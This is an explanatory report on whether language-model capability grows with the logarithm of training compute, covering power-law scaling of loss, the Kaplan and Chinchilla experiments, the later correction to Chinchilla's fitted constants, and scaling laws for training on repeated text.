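# Does AI capability grow with the logarithm of compute, and what would that mean for further investment?

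## What it means for capability to grow with the logarithm of compute

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to get better when developers train them with more computation. Developers have therefore multiplied the computation from one generation of models to the next, at growing cost. Whether the spending makes sense depends partly on how much each multiplication improves the models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known short answer in *Three Observations*, a blog post of 9 February 2025, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant chiefly training computation, data, and the computation a model uses to answer. He added that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains, and he cited "scaling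 laws" as the basis for this prediction.

The base-10 logarithm of a number rises by 1 each time the number is multiplied by 10. It is 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. If Altman is right, raising the resources behind a model from 1 unit to 10 improves it by the same amount as raising them from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes 100 times as many additional resources.

Altman's statement is imprecise in two ways. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what measurement would show that it "equals the log" of anything. And the scaling laws he relies on describe a model's error in predicting text, which is narrower than intelligence. That error falls as a power of compute rather than with its logarithm, though the two curves are hard to tell apart over a short range.

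### The basic quantities

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters (N in the formulas). It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats across an enormous body of text. Training compute (C) is the total arithmetic the process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives figures of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before.

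After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Once the model is in use, every answer requires further computation, known as inference compute.

Loss is the average penalty per token for a model's predictions on text it has not seen in training, so lower is better. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of one quarter, the penalty is 1.39. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers also call loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely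 tokens. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* explains how these measures relate to one another and to compression. A token with a probability of one quarter takes two bits to store, so a model that predicts better can compress the same text into less space. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats predictor and compressor as the same thing and argues that better compressors are the key to understanding the advance of AI.

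Pretraining loss is a clean measure of only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore improve its product a great deal without changing the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, and adds that the score shifts with the choice of test text and with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Loss per token is a poor way to compare models whose tokens differ in length. Dividing by the number of bytes of text removes part of the problem, and keeping the test text fixed removes another part. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra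 and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI kept the text fixed by scoring 13 of its models on one held-out dataset from its own codebase.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Altman's statement corresponds to this formula:

capability = a + b ln C

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is the score at the starting budget (where C = 1), and b sets how much each multiplication adds. The scaling laws for loss have another form:

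loss = E + A C^(−k)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains in the fitted formula however large the compute. Some of it exists because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "my favourite colour is" can continue in a dozen ways, and a predictor can at best give each one the right probability. A is the reducible loss at the starting budget, and the scaling exponent k sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

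The table shows both formulas over six tenfold increases in compute, using invented numbers. The logarithmic score starts at 0 and gains 10 points with each increase. The loss starts at 3, of which 1 is irreducible, and is shown for a slow case with an exponent of 0.05 and a fast case with an exponent of 0.15.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Logarithmic score | Loss, k = 0.05 | Fall from the row above | Loss, k = 0.15 | Fall from the row above |
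|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.000 | – | 3.000 | – |
| 10 | 10 | 2.783 | 0.217 | 2.416 | 0.584 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.589 | 0.194 | 2.002 | 0.414 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.416 | 0.173 | 1.710 | 0.293 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 2.262 | 0.154 | 1.502 | 0.207 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 2.125 | 0.137 | 1.356 | 0.147 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 2.002 | 0.122 | 1.252 | 0.104 |

Under the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Under the power law, it multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 0.89 in the slow case and 0.71 in the fast one, so the falls in loss shrink from row to row. In the slow case, the first two falls, 0.217 and 0.194, are so close that a little experimental noise could hide the difference.

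The algebra shows when the resemblance holds. C^(−k) is the same as e^(−k ln C), and for small values of k ln C that expands to

C^(−k) ≈ 1 − k ln C + (k ln C)²/2

If the squared term is negligible, the loss is approximately (E + A) − A k ln C, a straight line against the logarithm of compute. With k = 0.05 and a hundredfold range of compute, k ln C reaches only 0.23, and a straight line drawn between the two ends of the curve differs from it by at most 3% of the total fall in loss. With k = 0.15 and a millionfold range, k ln C reaches 2.07, the squared term is larger than the linear term, and the largest difference is about a quarter of the total fall.

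The difference between a power law and a logarithm matters most for forecasting. In the fast case, a straight line fitted to loss against the logarithm of compute over the first hundredfold increase, then extended to a millionfold increase, predicts a loss of 0.007. That is far below the irreducible loss of 1 and would mean predicting almost every token perfectly. The power law gives 1.252. In the slow case, the line predicts 1.77 and the power law gives 2.00, so the forecast is still too optimistic, but by less. Mistaking a power law in loss for a logarithm leads forecasters to expect too much from the next few multiplications of compute, and the error grows the further they extrapolate.

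A logarithmic relation looks straight on a chart when only the compute axis is logarithmic, and a power law without a floor looks straight when both axes are. Readers may take either line as a sign of steady returns. Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that many people had misread OpenAI's charts for its o1 model this way, because accuracy rose in a straight line while each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor.

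### Marginal and cumulative returns

Both formulas have diminishing returns, but that phrase covers two questions that investors and forecasters need to distinguish. One is how large the marginal return is, meaning how much the next unit of compute adds. The other is whether there is a limit to the cumulative return, which is what all the compute so far has added.

For the logarithm, the marginal return is b/C, so an extra FLOP adds a tenth as much to the score when the budget is ten times as large. In the table, the step from 40 to 50 points takes 90,000 times the starting budget, and the step from 50 to 60 takes 900,000 times. The score has no ceiling, since each further tenfold increase in compute adds another 10 points. Any limit would come from money, chips or electricity.

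A power law in loss also has a limit, because reducible loss can't fall below zero. In the fast case (k = 0.15), a millionfold increase in compute brings reducible loss down to 0.252, so even infinite further compute would lower it by less than half as much as the first tenfold increase did. The limit is much further off in the slow case (k = 0.05). Halving the reducible loss there takes about a millionfold increase in compute, compared with about a hundredfold in the fast case.

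Both formulas imply diminishing returns at every level of compute, so reporting that returns are diminishing adds little. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, proposes a more useful definition of the term as results worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, a developer could pay ten times as much for a modest gain without seeing diminishing returns, as long as the power laws predicted a gain of that size.

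Ord's Forethought essay draws a harsher conclusion from the same arithmetic. It describes the logarithmic charts for o1 as evidence of brute force, which is how computer scientists usually regard a method that needs exponentially growing resources for steady gains. Progress can still look fast because compute was growing about fourfold a year, on the estimates Ord used, and the logarithm of something that quadruples every year rises by the same amount every year. The score in the table would gain 6 points a year for as long as compute kept quadrupling. A chart of scores by date would show that steady progress but not the growth in compute behind it.

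### Capability has no natural unit

All this assumes a score that everyone accepts. Loss is well defined, but even then the shape of the returns depends on how it is expressed. If loss follows a power law in compute with no floor, each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the last. Ord prefers to use the reciprocal of loss, which he calls accuracy, and on that scale each tenfold increase adds more than the last. On a third scale, the negative logarithm of loss, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, so the relation is exactly logarithmic. If there is a floor, the same holds for the reducible loss. The three measures carry the same information and rank any set of models in the same order.

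Ord's version also puts the compute requirement in the least encouraging terms. With an exponent of 0.050, which OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much. In the very long run, though, a twentieth power grows more slowly than the exponential implied by a logarithm. The dispute over whether "accuracy" follows a power law or "capability" follows a logarithm may therefore be about how to label one curve.

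The same freedom exists for tests of what models can do. Any increasing transformation of a score is also a score, because it keeps the models in the same order, though it changes the gaps between them. Suppose there are seven models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and a test made up of tasks that take a skilled person one hour. We could report the share of tasks each model completes, its log-odds of success, or the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. To calculate the task length, we assume that a model's log-odds drop by 1 whenever the tasks become four times as long.

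| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Percent correct on one-hour tasks | Log-odds | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −3 | 56 seconds |
| 10 | 12% | −2 | 3 min 45 s |
| 100 | 27% | −1 | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 73% | 1 | 4 hours |
| 100,000 | 88% | 2 | 16 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 3 | 64 hours |

The table's columns measure the same models on different scales. Measured by percent correct, progress speeds up until the middle of the table and then slows, and by the last row a newspaper could report that AI progress had stalled. Measured in log-odds, capability grows exactly with the logarithm of compute. Measured by task length, capability quadruples with each tenfold increase in compute, so the first increase adds less than three minutes and the last adds 48 hours.

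Evaluators use scales like these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by the time human testers need for it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes means that it should succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, is closer to the log-odds column.

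The shape of the curve can also change with the choice of test, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a change of scale. When Epoch AI examined whether capabilities had accelerated, an index built on a coding test named WeirdML V2 fitted a single straight line, while other metrics showed faster progress from around the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch suggested that this was because WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. Finding such a cause requires looking at what the test involves, because no transformation of the score would reveal it.

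One reason to choose a particular scale is that it measures what the user needs. A firm that sells finished one-hour jobs has reason to count the percentage it can deliver, while a firm that wants to hand over a week's work has reason to care about task length. Another reason is that the trend is regular on that scale, but this is a weaker justification than it looks. If a researcher picks log-odds because it makes the trend straight, the straightness is partly a result of that choice. It becomes evidence when the line stays straight for later models on the same scale. Altman's sentence names no scale, so as it stands no result could contradict it.

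Loss itself could serve as the scale for capability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well the models compress text. If that relationship held everywhere, benchmark scores would follow the same power law as loss, levelling off as loss approached its floor, and Altman's logarithm would approximate that curve only over short ranges. The relationship cannot hold everywhere, because a percentage score stops at 100. Nor can we tell from a model's loss which abilities it has. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in a post reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

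## Training experiments that measure loss against compute, parameters and data

Researchers get the cleanest evidence about returns to compute by training many models of one design on one kind of text, varying the number of parameters and tokens, and recording each model's final loss. These experiments support a power law in which loss falls toward a floor as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, so each lowers loss by less than the one before. Under a logarithm, every tenfold increase would lower loss by the same amount, and the difference between the two curves is visible at the budgets developers now use. The distance between the largest models' loss and the floor is much less certain.

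### The first measurements

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in machine translation, image classification, language modelling and speech recognition. For each amount of data, they found the model size with the lowest error and plotted that error. The curves had the same shape in all four fields. With very little data, models did only slightly better than guessing. With more data, error fell as a power of the amount of data over a long range, then levelled off because of noise in the data. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the experiment in her review *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), which the Chinese outlet 机器之心 translated in *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026).

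When Hestness's team changed a model's architecture, the curve of error against training data moved up or down, but its exponent hardly changed. The exponent seemed to depend on the task. If so, a better architecture reaches a given error with less data, but each tenfold increase in data still removes the same share of the reducible error as before.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularized the method in 2020. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, tokens and compute when nothing else limited the model. The table gives the three exponents and what each implies.

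| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000-fold |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about a millionfold |

Ord derives his twentieth power from the compute exponent. The blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* uses the 16% figure for parameters to show investors that a small exponent implies diminishing returns.

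Large models learned more from each token than small ones, so Kaplan's team also advised developers to train a very large model and end training well before it stopped improving. For every tenfold increase in compute, the team recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. A thousandfold increase would mean 166 times the parameters and 6 times the tokens. The flagship models of the next two years had roughly these proportions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

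### The Chinchilla experiments

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and tokens.

One method was to train models of a handful of sizes on varying amounts of text and note which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix the compute and vary the size. Within a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so plotting loss against size gives a U-shaped curve, which researchers call an IsoFLOP profile. Loss is high for very small models because they lack the capacity to use all their training text, and for very large ones because they train on too little. A parabola fitted to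 the points locates the minimum, and repeating this at several budgets shows how the best size grows with compute.

The remaining way was to fit a formula to all the runs at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from having a finite amount of text. The five fitted constants are E, A, B, α and β.

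To turn this into a statement about compute, we need the cost of a run. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

For a given budget, D therefore equals C/(6N), and the reducible loss depends on N alone:

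A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more text, so the developer gains nothing by shifting compute from one to the other. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

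where G is (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold budget pays for ten times as many of each.

Putting this N back into A/N^α gives a term that shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The text penalty stays in constant proportion to it, so the whole reducible loss shrinks at that rate:

reducible loss = constant × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

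When α and β are equal, αβ/(α+β) is half of either exponent, because each increase in compute has to be divided between a bigger model and more text.

All three estimates implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann's team tested this by training a model named Chinchilla with roughly the compute used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other larger models on a wide range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. The comparison is strong evidence about how to allocate compute, since it doesn't depend on any of the fitted constants.

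### An error in the fitted formula

The constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained with about 20. DeepMind had not released its data, so the team reconstructed runs from the file of a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This recovered 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

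The published formula fitted those runs badly, and its stated precision was implausible. Hoffmann's team had put the exponent for parameter growth between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

There were two causes. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens that rounding alone inflates the text penalty by about 13%. The larger problem was in the fitting program, which searches for the constants that give the smallest error. Hoffmann's team had set it to average the error over the runs instead of summing it. The resulting numbers were so small that they triggered the program's stopping rule early, while the constants were still near their starting guesses. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

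| Constant | Original fit (unrounded) | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 | – |

The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. The correction also changes the expected returns, because it raises the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and makes the loss above that floor fall faster. The estimate of B is still very imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size.

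Later work has mostly supported this allocation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance held. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two other groups that found parameters and data should grow roughly in proportion. One of them, Bi and colleagues (2024), also found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data.

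### The loss at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

For a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, C/6 is 1.67 × 10²³ and the corrected constants give a G of 0.120. The formula then gives 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion tokens. The penalty for finite model size, 482.01/N^0.3478, is 0.073, and the penalty for finite training text, 2085.43/D^0.3658, is 0.069. Together they give a reducible loss of 0.143, and adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.960. The table repeats the calculation for larger budgets and for the original constants.

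| Constants | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 18 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| Corrected | 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.34 trillion | 17 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| Corrected | 10²⁶ | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 16 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| Original | 10²⁴ | 52 billion | 3.21 trillion | 62 | 0.207 | 1.900 |
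| Original | 10²⁵ | 148 billion | 11.2 trillion | 76 | 0.145 | 1.838 |
| Original | 10²⁶ | 424 billion | 39.3 trillion | 93 | 0.101 | 1.795 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 34% with the corrected constants and by 30% with the original ones. Because the reducible loss is already small, the total loss falls by only 0.048 with the first tenfold increase and 0.032 with the second, whereas a logarithmic relation would have made the two falls equal. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, falls from 7.1 to 6.8 and then to 6.6.

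Under the formula, increasing compute beyond 10²⁶ FLOP could lower the loss by at most another 0.063, which is less than the 0.080 reduction from the hundredfold increase between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula also treats all 16.4 trillion tokens of the largest run as fresh text, which developers may not have.

Kaplan's law has no floor, so it predicts that every tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the total loss. Starting from 1.960, a single tenfold increase would reduce the loss to 1.747, already below the floor of the corrected Chinchilla formula. The two groups used different text, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but the formulas do differ in shape. An investor who relied on Kaplan's exponent would expect that step to reduce loss by more than four times as much as the Chinchilla formula predicts.

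The loss predicted by the formula is much less sensitive to the ratio of tokens to parameters. At 10²⁵ FLOP, halving the parameters and doubling the tokens raises the reducible loss by only 3%. Making up that difference takes about 18% more training compute, but the smaller model costs roughly half as much to run per token. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget and doesn't account for running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that many developers therefore train small models on far more text than that ratio would give.

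### Why the two groups disagreed about model size

Kaplan's team found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives an exponent of 0.51. Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference, but not all of them are compatible with each other.

Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the difference between the Kaplan and Hoffmann results to how each team counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left embeddings out of the parameter count, while Hoffmann's team included them. The choice matters mainly for small models, where embeddings can outnumber all the other parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and embeddings 512 numbers long, the embeddings take 25.6 million parameters, about as many as the rest of an eight-layer network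 of that width.

This changes the exponent because the embeddings grow more slowly than the rest of the network. The embeddings grow in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows with the cube of the width if depth increases in step. In a tiny model made up mostly of embeddings, the total number of parameters therefore grows only as the cube root of the number that Kaplan's team counted. Measured by their count, the size penalty falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α. Replacing α with α/3 in the formula for the best split, β/(α+β), gives 0.76 with the corrected constants, close to Kaplan's 0.73. As the embeddings become negligible, the figure returns to 0.51. On this account, Kaplan's rule described small models fairly well but failed when developers extended it to large ones. *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) reports that Weng takes this view too.

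Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found experimental support for this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They trained small two-layer transformers and could reproduce the discrepancy by excluding embedding parameters from the count or including them.

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then made three changes, one at a time, until they arrived at Chinchilla's. First, they counted the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and takes up much of a small model's compute. Second, they shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises from near zero. Kaplan's team had used 3,000 warm-up steps for every model, which is a large part of a short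 run. Third, they tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each model size.

Better warm-up and tuning lowered the loss a good deal for small models but only marginally for large ones. An experimenter who tunes small models badly will therefore overstate the returns to compute, because part of the apparent gain comes from the small models' poor tuning.

Hoffmann's team had instead suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team trained all models on the same number of tokens with the same schedule, in which the learning rate shrinks to zero by the end of the run. Loss usually drops as the rate shrinks, so a loss measured halfway through a long run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there. This makes training on less text look worse than it is.

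In a July 2026 blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, Diogo Almeida, who worked on training large models at OpenAI when the paper came out, called this set-up a bug. The Chinese outlet 新智元 recounted his argument in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. Every model received about 130 billion tokens, which was ample for the small ones and too little for the large ones. Each model's loss curve went flat because the learning rate was approaching zero, but the researchers took the flat curve to mean that more text would not help. Almeida conceded that he had also missed the problem at the time.

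The explanations conflict most over the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues reproduced Chinchilla's result without matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, and concluded that careful decay was not essential. That should not have been possible if the schedule were the main cause, so their finding counts against both Almeida's account and the original suspicion at DeepMind, at least as complete explanations. Porian and colleagues disagree less with Pearce and Song, who identify one cause rather than three. Their explanations overlap, since the last layer and the embeddings both scale with the vocabulary and matter most in small models. The reproductions deserve more weight than Almeida's argument because changing the suspected cause in those experiments changed the exponent.

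The corrected formula suggests that less compute was wasted than the trillion's worth claimed in 新智元's headline. Gopher's parameters and tokens give a reducible loss of 0.182, which a model with well-balanced parameters and data would reach with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Gopher used. A developer who followed Kaplan's advice at that scale paid roughly double for training, and the resulting model was also expensive to run.

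### What a fitted curve can show

There is good evidence that loss follows some kind of power law. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which approach their floor much faster. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for loss against tokens, and 5 to 100 times smaller in all but one case for loss against parameters. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) found that loss is also regular during training, with the full loss curves of compute-optimal models falling onto a single curve after a simple rescaling.

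The exponent depends heavily on the assumed floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, and the effect on the compute exponent can be larger still. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.93 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 2.31 at 10²¹. A researcher with only those two points would calculate an exponent of 0.052 if they assumed no floor. Kaplan's team worked in about this range, since training its largest model on 130 billion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team's exponent of 0.050, which assumes no floor, and the corrected formula's 0.178, which includes one, may largely describe the same curve.

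The floor is hard to measure because no one has trained a model that reaches it. The original and corrected estimates differ by 0.124, which is more than the reducible loss that the corrected formula leaves at 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard error of 0.03 is about half the reducible loss that remains at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can therefore use these experiments to estimate roughly what share of the reducible loss the next tenfold increase in compute will remove, but can't estimate with any confidence how large the reducible loss is.

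Small choices in the fitting add to the uncertainty. DeepTech深科技 describes an interactive simulation in Weng's review that lets readers change the noise in the data, the number of digits in the recorded losses and the range of runs in the fit, and see how minor changes lead to very different forecasts. Czech and colleagues (2026) reported systematic biases in the parabolas that researchers fit to IsoFLOP profiles.

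All of this matters more the further a forecast goes beyond the data. The largest runs behind the Chinchilla fit took at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the 10²⁶ rows of the table above lie some 2,000 times outside its range. A formula that fits closely inside the range can still be far off outside it. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula that keeps separate exponents for parameters and tokens, as Chinchilla's does, but lets the two interact, as Kaplan's does. On one large set of runs, Chinchilla's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%. Inside the fitted range, the error was 0.77 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.41 for the new one, but for the most distant runs it rose to 2.46 and 2.32. When the formulas were fitted to a sparser selection of runs, the errors on the most distant runs were 9.82 for Chinchilla's and 1.57 for the new one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes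 this problem, in which quite different formulas can fit the same training runs almost equally well.

A broken power law is the alternative that should worry forecasters most. It has one exponent up to some level of compute and another beyond it, with a smooth bend between them. If the exponent of the corrected formula halved at 10²⁴ FLOP, the reducible loss at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 0.095 instead of 0.063. A hundredfold increase in compute would then bring only the improvement expected from a tenfold increase. Both curves fit equally well when all the training runs are far below the bend, so a larger run is needed to tell them apart.

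## Training experiments in which fresh text runs short

The Chinchilla formula treats repeated text as new text, which did little harm while text was plentiful. But the best number of training tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3% for web text. At those rates, developers need about twice as much text each year, while the supply barely grows.

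A developer who runs out of fresh text can train on the same text again. Each full pass over the data is called an epoch. In experiments, the first few passes improve the model almost as much as fresh text would. After that, the returns to compute drop below what the standard law predicts, and with ordinary training settings more compute eventually makes the model worse.

### What a repeated token is worth

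In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In one set of runs, they held compute fixed and varied the amount of unique text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

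To fit these results they replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U R\* (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is the number of passes minus one. R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, the formula gives nearly U(1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as fresh text. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 64 are worth 15.8, with a limit of 16 however many times the text is repeated.

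The formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with more training. This can happen through overfitting, when the model memorises quirks of its training text and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff's team saw it in runs of 44 passes but left it out of the formula, expecting that suitable training settings could prevent it. But it is not rare. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), 21 of the 80 repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. Effective data can't reproduce that result, because D′ never falls below U.

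### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Two papers from May 2026 put overfitting into the law. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full and then add a separate penalty:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P R^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The penalty is zero for a single pass over the text. It grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. The fitted exponent on repeats, δ, is 1.68, so each further repeat adds more to the penalty than the last. A simpler version, P × R × N/U, has one constant (P) instead of four, where R is the number of repeats, N is the size of the model and U is the amount of unique text.

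The team fitted the law to 153 runs on web text. These runs used models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, and up to 16 passes over the data. The team also refitted every formula to Muennighoff's published runs. The table shows how much of the variation in loss each formula explains among runs with repeated data.

| Formula | Lovelace and colleagues' runs | Muennighoff and colleagues' runs |
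|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 58% | 84% |
| Effective data and effective parameters | 58% | 87% |
| Penalty with one constant | 95% | 94% |
| Penalty with four constants | 99% | 96% |

A law that fits the data well can still recommend a poor model, so they also trained the models that each law recommended. With 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula recommends 280 million parameters and 12 passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 25.3. Muennighoff's formula recommends 500 million parameters and 7 passes, which gave 23.9. The new law recommends 700 million and 5 passes, which gave 22.9. Its recommendations also gave the lowest perplexity at the two other budgets they tried.

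That reverses Muennighoff's advice, which was to put most extra compute into more passes and less into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff's team used, which came from DeepMind's runs and fit the team's own single-pass runs poorly. When refitted to those single-pass runs, Muennighoff's formula also favours larger models and fewer passes.

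Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, build the law differently. With T for all tokens read, including repeats, their formula is:

loss = E + (L₀ − E) h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h account for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between the floor and L₀.

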